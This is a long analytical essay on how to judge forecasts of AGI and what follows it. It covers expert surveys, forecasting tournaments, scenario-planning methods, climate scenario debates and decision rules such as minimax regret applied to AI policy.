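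The wording of a question can move forecasts by 10 to 15 years, almost as much as a year of news does. Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a particular year. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but the second produced later dates.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked the milestones that AI experts had forecast in 2016 as part of the same series of surveys. It calculated a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Some of the milestones were hard to judge, and the analyst changed his mind about two of them.

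Experienced amateurs have also found AI hard to forecast. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The forecasters' average score was 0.7, compared with about 2.2 on the site's other questions of this type, where higher is better and treating all outcomes as equally likely scores 0. They expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power, so they probably underestimated how much capability developers would get from each chip.

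### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

If experts know the subject and successful forecasters know how to forecast, each group might learn from the other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2022 tournament on existential risk tested this. The tournament brought together specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and "superforecasters", who had earned the title by doing exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. The 169 participants first forecast alone and then argued in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuading others.

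The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported the median forecasts in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Specialists gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI, and four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

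Two people who consider each other equally honest and well informed should each move towards the other's view when they disagree. The participants mostly didn't, so either they trusted their own side more or the debate was poor. There is some evidence that the debate was poor. Participants recalled hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply, and 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

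The specialists were also unusual in that about 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays close attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some participants' estimates may also have depended heavily on the answer format. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, but said it hadn't been a focus of the design.

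By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The organisers reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities the groups gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
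| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on every row. If the four results were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in their favour. But the results aren't independent, because faster-than-expected progress in language models could have caused all four. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

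The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Specialists in climate technology expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. Perhaps specialists are generally too optimistic about their own technology, and AI was the case where great optimism turned out to be right. Individuals in both groups were also less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because little happened on the questions asked.

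### What the standing panel expects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts whom the institute now surveys regularly, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the industry. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, so the median does not represent them well.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AGI from April and May. Its definition of AGI is much stricter than Genewein and colleagues' median-human standard. The system has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050,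 with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, around 2057. In sharp contrast, the *AI 2027* forecasters give more capable AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too low. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour programming tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, soon after that survey, AI also reached the score on a coding benchmark that the panel had expected by 2030.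 The experts made all these forecasts before METR's assessment of Anthropic and may have changed their minds since.

The panel also considered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently, and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

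Growth of 5% a year doubles output in about 14 years. Christiano's "slow takeoff" needs a doubling in four years, or about 19% a year, so most of these experts seem to expect something much more gradual than what he calls slow. However, the question would miss a burst of growth in the 2030s that ended by 2050. The panel's answers also don't show whether the experts have good reasons to expect gradual growth or have stayed close to the growth rates they know.

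### A divide between laboratories and universities

Interviews can show more of the reasoning. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, spoke to 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Beyond that they disagreed. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas, and were more sceptical about explosive growth. (The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, which is weaker than a rate of progress that keeps rising.)

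The participants offered several explanations for the divide. One company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had heard many arguments that progress would stop and had seen them fail. If that is the main reason, outsiders should give the laboratories' view extra weight. But believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, and the companies have to impress investors. Academics face pressure in the other direction. One said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another described scepticism as part of the culture.

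None of these explanations rules out the others, and 25 interviews can't measure how much each contributes. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of their participants through personal connections and recommendations. They don't claim the sample is representative. METR's later findings at Anthropic favour the laboratories' view that AI would soon speed up research, but don't settle whether the acceleration can continue, which the academics doubted.

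### Asking better questions without an answer key

Researchers have developed several ways to improve group judgements when nobody can check the answer. One of the oldest is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer created at RAND in the 1950s. Experts write down their estimates anonymously, which keeps a famous professor from dominating the group. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. The estimates usually converge, but that can happen because people have learned something or because they dislike being the outlier.

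The mathematician Roger Cooke gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Each expert states ranges for quantities that the organiser knows and the expert doesn't, such as past failure rates of a type of valve. Suppose two experts each give ten ranges and say there is a 90% chance that each range contains the true value. The first expert's ranges contain nine of the true values, and the second's contain only four. A well-calibrated expert would do as badly as the second only about once in 7,000 tries, so the second expert gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative.

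For AGI, the organiser would have to take the test questions from things that have already happened, such as chip production or benchmark scores. An expert who can judge how much she knows about chips may not be able to judge how much she knows about superintelligence.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the median answer of another group of capable forecasters, so it can be used when the true answer is unknown. If forecasters expect the other group to think carefully, their best strategy is usually to think carefully themselves. But a forecaster whose unusual insight leads her to believe the risk is 20% will score best by saying 5% if she expects the other group to say 5%. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have had better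 judgement, or just a better sense of what most people would say.

People can also easily confuse a forecast of opinions with a forecast of events. The institute corrected its description of one panel result after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected. The question was which scenario the panel would later choose, but the original wording did not clearly distinguish this from the probability of the scenario itself.

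### Finding the point of disagreement

A conditional question asks for a forecast on the assumption that something else happens. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Suppose two people accept both figures and, for simplicity, ignore speeds in between. If one gives rapid progress a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, their overall risk estimates are 9.2% and 2.8%. These estimates differ only because the two people disagree about how fast AI will progress.

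The same approach can help people choose what to investigate. Suppose Dina gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving within two years of AGI, and Erik gives it 10%. They consider two pieces of evidence. One is a trial of whether extra AI researchers still speed up progress when the number of chips stays fixed. The other is whether AI scores above 95% on a mathematics test next year.

For each, they state how likely they think a "yes" is, and what they would believe about superintelligence after a "yes" and after a "no". The average of those two beliefs, weighted by probability, must equal their original figure. For Dina and the trial, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

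| Estimate | Dina | Erik | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of superintelligence now | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| Chance that the trial shows a speed-up | 80% | 10% | |
| Superintelligence if it does | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Superintelligence if it doesn't | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| Chance that AI passes the test | 95% | 90% | |
| Superintelligence if it does | 61% | 10.5% | 50.5 |
| Superintelligence if it doesn't | 41% | 5.5% | 35.5 |

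The trial would reduce the gap from 50 points to 15 whatever the result. The mathematics test would probably leave it unchanged, so Dina and Erik should spend their money on the trial. They should also publish these figures beforehand, because people who lose an argument often find a reason to discount the evidence.

Conditional answers don't show what a policy would achieve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example in which a bad economy helps the opposition win an election and then continues. The economy is more likely to be bad if the opposition wins, but the opposition didn't cause it. Similarly, the panel's estimates of 10% and 2% don't show that slowing AI would cut the risk by 8 percentage points, because a world with rapid progress may also have more reckless companies or weaker governments.

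### Does skill at short-term questions carry over?

The institute hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the most accurate participants in the 2022 tournament held no consistent position on long-term risks. All the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of those risks were close to zero.

This shows only that skilled forecasters disagree about the long term. Some of them may be right because of their skill, so short-term skill could still be useful for long-term forecasting. The test was also weak, since 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.27. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030, which may be too late for anyone deciding what to do about AGI.

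In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters competed with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between them. On ordinary questions, the programs now have skill that took the best humans years to develop. But Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year.

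Success at forecasting politics and economics therefore hasn't carried over fully even to next year's AI, let alone to events after AGI. The pattern may not be unique to AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms, forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

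Forecasters could get more relevant practice in artificial worlds. The institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about the growth of civilisations. An experimenter can replay a game many times from the same position to measure the probability of even a "one-off" event, or change one decision and see what follows. The tests should show how much worse forecasters do on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They won't show how AGI will behave, because the game's designers wrote all the rules.

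### When agreement is evidence

Combining forecasts usually helps because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

If all experts' errors are about the same size and any two have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth as much as

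n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed would be worth about three independent experts. The panel of 339 would be worth only slightly more, about 3.3, and no number of experts could be worth more than 1 / 0.3, also about 3.3.

Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of what follows AGI, but it is probably substantial. Researchers read the same papers, use the same benchmarks and move between a few companies. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed generally said that their own co-workers shared their views. Even the superforecasters and specialists of 2022, who disagreed so much about extinction, made the same kind of mistake about AI benchmarks.

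Agreement is more informative when it comes from people who usually disagree. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-term indicators. That makes those forecasts more credible, but it also means that the outcomes will do little to show which side is right about extinction.

An expert's opinion is also stronger evidence when it goes against what her surroundings encourage. Suppose a researcher at a company has a 90% chance of saying that the path to automated research is clear if it is, and a 70% chance of saying so if it isn't. If she says the path is clear, the likelihood ratio is only 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1 in favour of a clear path. If she says it isn't, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.1, or 3 to 1 against. At a university where sceptical colleagues would make fun of the idea, the more informative opinion would be that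 the path is clear.

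## What can scenarios offer where forecasts cannot be checked?

Someone who doesn't trust any probability estimate for what follows AGI can still prepare for several possible futures. Planners do this with scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of how the future could go. They can write a scenario without thinking it the most likely outcome. In scenario mapping, planners write a small set of scenarios that differ in important respects and ask how well a policy would work in each. *AI 2027*, by contrast, follows a single path that splits into two endings.

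### From nuclear war to the price of oil

The strategist Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND in the 1950s and took the word "scenario" from the film industry. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so Kahn had no statistics on how one might begin or end. Instead, he wrote step-by-step accounts of imagined wars to make officials think about what they would do if deterrence failed. Critics accused him of making nuclear war seem acceptable.

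Pierre Wack brought scenarios to the oil company Shell. Around 1970, most oil executives expected supply to keep growing at stable prices. Wack's team considered the interests of the exporting countries and saw that some would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, and so would have little reason to pump more oil. The team presented Shell's managers with a scenario in which prices rose sharply. Prices roughly quadrupled in late 1973 and early 1974, and by Wack's account the managers reacted faster than their competitors because they had already thought about such a rise.

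Wack separated events already under way from events still open. Heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin, he said, means a flood downstream within days. In AI, the chip factories now under construction similarly limit how much computing power companies can have in two years. But the evidence from Shell covers one company's success in one crisis, and it comes mainly from people who took part. Nobody has a full list of the scenarios that prepared companies for events that never happened.

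### Morphological analysis, step by step

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to search for new kinds of jet engine. An analyst lists the uncertain factors and the values each could take, forms every combination, removes the inconsistent ones and picks a varied few from the rest. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used this method to build the five scenarios in *Advanced AI*. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that has also published an account of the process.

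The team began by listing 25 factors that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions. It cut the list to nine by dropping those it thought were mainly causes or results of others. For example, it dropped job losses because they depend largely on how well AI can work on its own. It also dropped a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, because it thought the main effect would be a higher chance of misalignment (AI with goals its developers didn't intend). Rival accounts of what follows AGI disagree about how fast that jump would be, so the nine factors leave out much of the dispute.

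Each of the nine factors can take one of two values, true or false. Automated AI research counts as true if AI can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. A multilateral safety agreement counts as true only if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. Using two values per factor keeps the number of combinations manageable but hides differences of degree. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but automated AI research would probably still count as false, the same as if there were no speed-up.

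Nine true-or-false factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Instead of judging each one separately, the team ruled out pairs and triplets of values. It ruled out combining an escalating AI race between the US and Chinese governments with a lack of automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without very rapid gains. This removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. It also ruled out powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) without large-scale misuse. This removes a quarter of the remaining 384, leaving 288.

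Both rules involve debatable judgements. The United States and China might race for military AI even if AI never automated research, as countries have raced for other weapons. The team found it plausible that open-weight models would not be misused, but thought misuse was more relevant to policy. That choice makes the set gloomier than the team's own view of what could happen, so readers can't estimate the chance of trouble by counting scenarios.

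To get a spread of scenarios, the team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, wrote each one year by year, and asked about 20 experts for comments. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some feedback suggested a long standoff instead, so the final version includes both. The experts included Tom Davidson as well as Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*, so the scenarios aren't independent of those forecasters' views.

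| Scenario | What happens | Two endings | Assumed yearly growth in computing power of the largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Data and investment run short | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | 2.5 times |
| Big AI | A few US firms dominate | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | 3 times |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident slows development | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | 3.25 times |
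| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | Multipolar World; Hot War | 3.25 times |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | 3.5 times |

The growth rates fall over time in every scenario, fastest in The Plateau. The team offers these rates for comparing the scenarios, not as predictions. It recommends using the scenarios to test policies. For example, an official could ask whether a plan for retraining workers would still help in The Agent Economy, where tireless digital workers do much of the work.

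AI scenarios go out of date quickly. The UK Government Office for Science has already replaced its 2023 set because AI, investment and geopolitics have changed so much. The new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, combines six uncertainties into five scenarios. In one, The Plateau, progress has largely stalled by late 2026. METR found the opposite at Anthropic, so the early dates in that scenario were wrong, although a plateau could still begin later.

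### Detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

The Decentralised Mayhem ending requires at least five things to happen. A huge training run has to produce reliable AI agents, and a company that publishes its models has to match them. That company then has to release its model, outsiders have to remove the safeguards without weakening it, and criminals have to use the result on a large scale. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

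0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Every step is likely, but the whole story will probably not happen. Each added detail, such as the month in which the safeguards fail, makes it less likely.

Readers often find a scenario more likely when it has more detail, because details make a story easier to picture. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated this at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked some of the professionals there how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations that year. The second group gave a probability about three times as high as the first group's. But an invasion followed by a break in relations can't be more likely than a break in relations, because it is only one of the ways a break could happen.

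Multiplying the steps can also produce a probability that is much too low. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the later chances should have been higher. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and adds that people who list stages often forget other routes to the same result. For example, even without any open-weight model, AI could cause a wave of cyberattacks if criminals stole a closed one.

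Tetlock found another problem when he asked experts to imagine in detail how various futures could come about, including the break-up of Canada. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to many of the outcomes they had considered, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to more than one. Experts who drew on many ideas had been better forecasters than those with one big theory, but they were more susceptible to this effect, perhaps because they found it easier to imagine each story.

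Suppose someone reads a set of AI scenarios, then gives a plateau a 30% chance, gradual progress 50% and fast progress 40%. Only one of the three can happen, but the figures add up to 120%. That leaves her open to a Dutch book, as Clara was. Dividing each figure by 1.2 makes them add up to 100%, but they may still be wrong. If she had read three stories about fast progress and one about a plateau, she would probably have raised her figure for fast progress more.

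Scenario planners can reply that they never asked for probabilities, and that they want people to take neglected possibilities more seriously. Doing so is often an improvement for someone who has never thought about a particular future. The danger of taking a scenario too seriously is greater for people who already think about AI constantly and have read many vivid accounts of superintelligence.

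### The climate scenario dispute

Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions this century and said that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider disagreed, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that combating global warming requires an assessment of how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the 40 scenarios.

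Schneider (2006) later set out his reasons at length in *Climate Change*. Risk is probability times consequences, so a politician choosing between spending on climate and spending on housing needs to know both the probability and the consequences. The impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid would be an unimaginable catastrophe, but few people work on preventing one because the odds are about one in 100 million a year. He put the chance of serious climate effects at one in two or more. He argued that if experts refuse to give odds, politicians will have to guess what the experts think.

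He also used to ask his audiences which of two scenarios was more probable, an egalitarian world with low emissions or a rich world that burns a lot of fossil fuel. Of the thousands who raised their hands over the years, no more than six chose the egalitarian world. This suggests that people rank scenarios even when their authors decline to, though a show of hands can't establish which scenario is more likely.

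Supporters of scenarios without probabilities distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) accept probabilities for physical quantities, such as how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Researchers can estimate this warming by comparing climate models with temperature records since 1856. The paper is more wary of probabilities for emissions, which depend on politics, technology and economic growth. These affect one another and may not behave as they did in the last century. Officials also tend to believe the probabilities that suit their values. In AI, researchers could similarly estimate a distribution for how fast algorithms improve, but they have much less evidence about whether the United States and China will sign a treaty.

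### What happened to the high-emissions pathway

Later climate reports used a pathway with very high emissions, first called RCP8.5 and then SSP5-8.5. It had no official probability, but many studies and news reports treated it as "business as usual". *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, April 2026) says that its emission levels "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* says that actual emissions have mostly followed the middle of the range. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026), a newsletter by a long-standing critic of the pathway, reports that the highest scenario in the new set has less than half as much carbon dioxide as the old pathway.

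Donald Trump responded to the retirement of the RCP8.5 emissions scenario with "GOOD RIDDANCE", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. Hausfather, Peters and Forster quote him in *On the death of RCP8.5* as saying that the UN committee had admitted its projections were wrong. RCP8.5 was a scenario with no probability attached, not a projection, though many people had used it as one. Its retirement also doesn't rule out severe climate change, and Utrecht University says that warming above 4°C remains possible.

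Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities for the new set, and say that plausibility is a subjective judgement. But they do make rough judgements of probability, because they require each scenario to have a "non-negligible likelihood" and expect the highest and lowest to be less likely than those in between.

Schneider was right that people would supply their own odds if the experts gave none. His opponents also had a point, because few in 2001 expected renewable energy to become so cheap, so a precise probability from that year might have been badly wrong. A label such as "possible but unlikely" could have prevented much of the misuse without claiming more knowledge than anyone had.

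The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving likelihoods for its ten endings, because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there. A minister who reads all ten still has to decide which ones to spend money preparing for, and she will probably rely on her own guess or on whichever story she remembers best.

### Decisions under deep uncertainty

Lempert and colleagues define deep uncertainty as a situation in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how probable its inputs are, or how to value the results. All three problems apply to what follows AGI. Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion, they give very different probabilities for such an explosion, and some would welcome a world that others would consider a disaster.

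The usual method, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act", starts with agreed probabilities and looks for the policy with the best expected result. In robust decision-making, analysts start with the policies and run each one through thousands of simulated futures based on different assumptions about how the world works. They find the futures in which a promising policy does badly and work out what these have in common. Then they look for a cheap way to protect the policy against those futures, and tell decision-makers about any weakness that remains.

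Probabilities come in at the end of this process, as thresholds. In one climate study, the best strategy for cutting emissions in the near term depended mainly on the chances of severe climate damage and of large swings in the climate. The study calculated how probable each would have to be before another strategy became better.

The approach still depends on subjective judgement, because analysts choose the models, the range of assumptions and the policies to compare. A policy that looks robust may also fail in a future that nobody simulated. Lempert and colleagues say their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual method, because people have to decide openly which dangers to accept. They think the usual method is probably more useful where science can define the problem well, or where there are few ways to protect against several dangers at once.

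### A regret table

In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for choosing between policies without knowing how probable each future is. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available policy for that future. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret, across all the futures considered, is smallest.

Suppose a government can prepare fully now for what follows AGI, wait, or monitor progress while keeping money and staff in reserve. The losses below are invented numbers.

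| Policy | Plateau | Gradual progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Waiting | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Monitoring with reserves | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Waiting has the lowest loss in a plateau (0), monitoring if progress is gradual (2), and full preparation if progress is fast (2). Subtracting the lowest loss in each column from every loss in that column gives the regrets.

| Policy | Plateau | Gradual progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
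|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Waiting | 0 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Monitoring with reserves | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The rule selects monitoring because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other policy. Monitoring is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is never far from the best. This choice depends on the losses, which are also guesses. The next table shows the largest regrets when one loss is changed at a time.

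| Change | Full preparation | Waiting | Monitoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring loses 10 in the fast future, not 6 | 6 | 18 | 8 | Full preparation |
| Full preparation loses 3 in a plateau, not 6 | 3 | 18 | 4 | Full preparation |
| Waiting loses 4 in the fast future, not 20 | 6 | 3 | 4 | Waiting |
| Waiting loses 1,000 in the fast future, not 20 | 6 | 998 | 4 | Monitoring |

Making the disaster that follows from waiting fifty times worse doesn't change the choice, because the rule already excludes waiting. The choice between full preparation and monitoring depends on whether the reserves would be ready in time. If progress were too fast for that, monitoring could lose almost as much as waiting.

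Savage's rule can also change its choice when a policy nobody wants is added. Suppose a fourth policy would gain 1 in the fast future but lose 30 in each of the others. Nobody would choose it, since its largest regret is 30. But the best result in the fast future is now a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 2, so the largest regret for monitoring rises from 4 to 7. The largest regret for full preparation remains 6, so the rule now selects full preparation. Many people think such a policy shouldn't affect the choice between the others.

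A threshold avoids that problem without requiring people to agree on a probability. If the plateau and gradual progress are equally likely, monitoring has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of fast progress is below about 43%. Above that, full preparation is better. Someone who gives fast progress a 10% chance and someone who gives it 35% can therefore both support monitoring. Someone who gives it 60% would favor full preparation, and their disagreement with the other two would again depend on a probability that nobody can check.

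### RAND's advice on using forecasts

Sarma and colleagues apply the same approach to AGI in their review for RAND. Language models wrote most of the review under the researchers' direction. The researchers checked the text and corrected it where the models had invented references or overstated how confident a source was. The review summarises other people's work, so its agreement with a forecast is not additional evidence for that forecast.

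Its main advice is to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to optimise policy around one date. Defence planners already take this approach when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, even if they consider it unlikely, because it would be serious and hard to handle without a plan. Better forecasting still helps, because officials can use it to decide what to watch and when to reconsider a plan.

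Sarma and colleagues recommend watching five kinds of evidence, each connected to a dispute about AI.

| What to watch | What it could help to settle |
|---|---|
| Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Whether current methods can reach AGI |
| The share of AI research that AI does | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Productivity across the economy | How fast AI will change the economy |
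| The cost of the largest training runs and the gains from them | Whether extra computing power still brings large improvements |
| Tests of hacking, biological and autonomous abilities | Whether AI has become a greater security danger |

They also suggest triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is far away. One would be AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and another would be the automation of more than half of AI research.

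But they doubt that governments should use such thresholds to trigger responses automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Useful thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their significance when AI reaches them. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is a recent example, since METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning level before the company said so.

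A tripwire can also become obsolete before anyone uses it. When Sarma and colleagues wrote their review in early 2026, the best models were well below expert level on FrontierMath. By September, GPT-6 Astra had almost solved even the test's hardest tier. On the other hand, a trigger that only leads to another meeting makes it easy for officials to do nothing. As a middle course, officials could agree in advance on who must review the plan and how quickly, while leaving the response open.

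The right evidence to wait for depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should take effect when an AI system first shows a dangerous ability in tests, before anyone releases it. They would have retraining and unemployment support follow actual job losses. But a government may need years to pass laws and build the systems that deliver such support, so it has to do that work before the losses appear.

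### The costs of preparing too early

Many people argue that preparing for AGI too early does much less harm than preparing too late. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators would have to improvise. If governments prepare for the early 2030s and it doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have hired technical staff and learned to test AI systems sooner than necessary, but the staff and the testing skills would still be useful.

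Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this argument. Money spent on unlikely futures can't be spent on present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open models and slow the use of AI for defence. Nobody can count the inventions people abandoned because of a rule, so these losses are easy to overlook. The argument can also justify almost any amount of spending, because a possible catastrophe can make every further precaution look worthwhile.

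The two sides disagree about the loss the regret table should assign to full preparation in a plateau. If early preparation mostly means hiring and testing, the loss may be closer to 3 than to 6, and at 3 full preparation becomes the choice. If it means strict limits on AI development, the loss could be much greater than 6. "Preparation" covers both, so people who argue about whether to prepare early may have different policies in mind.

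Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be useful in any future, such as technical expertise in government, independent testing of AI systems and ways to track their abilities. They treat strict near-term safety requirements differently, because these make sense only if AGI is close. This approach is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decisions open, since a measure such as a long pause in AI development would be valuable in some futures and very damaging in others.

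Time is also a problem for the measures that nearly everyone supports. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals would not be ready by then. They therefore advise governments to start immediately on the measures that can be finished quickly. For example, a government could assign existing staff to test new models within months, while a new agency might take years to set up.

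## How should a report that sets an agenda be weighed?

Officials who plan for several futures often learn about them from reports that map possibilities and list open questions. A prominent example is *From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues published in June 2026 and last revised in November. It contains little new data, so readers can't check it like an experiment, but they can judge whether its claims are likely to be true and, separately, whether its questions deserve research.

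### Accepting a claim and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means only spending time working on it. He thought scientists could reasonably pursue a young theory that was solving problems quickly while still accepting an older one that had solved more problems overall.

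In 1912, for example, Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic supported the idea, but nobody knew of a force strong enough to move a continent. Most geologists accepted it only in the 1960s, after new evidence from the sea floor. The philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argue that the idea was worth pursuing decades earlier, when geologists still had good reasons not to accept it.

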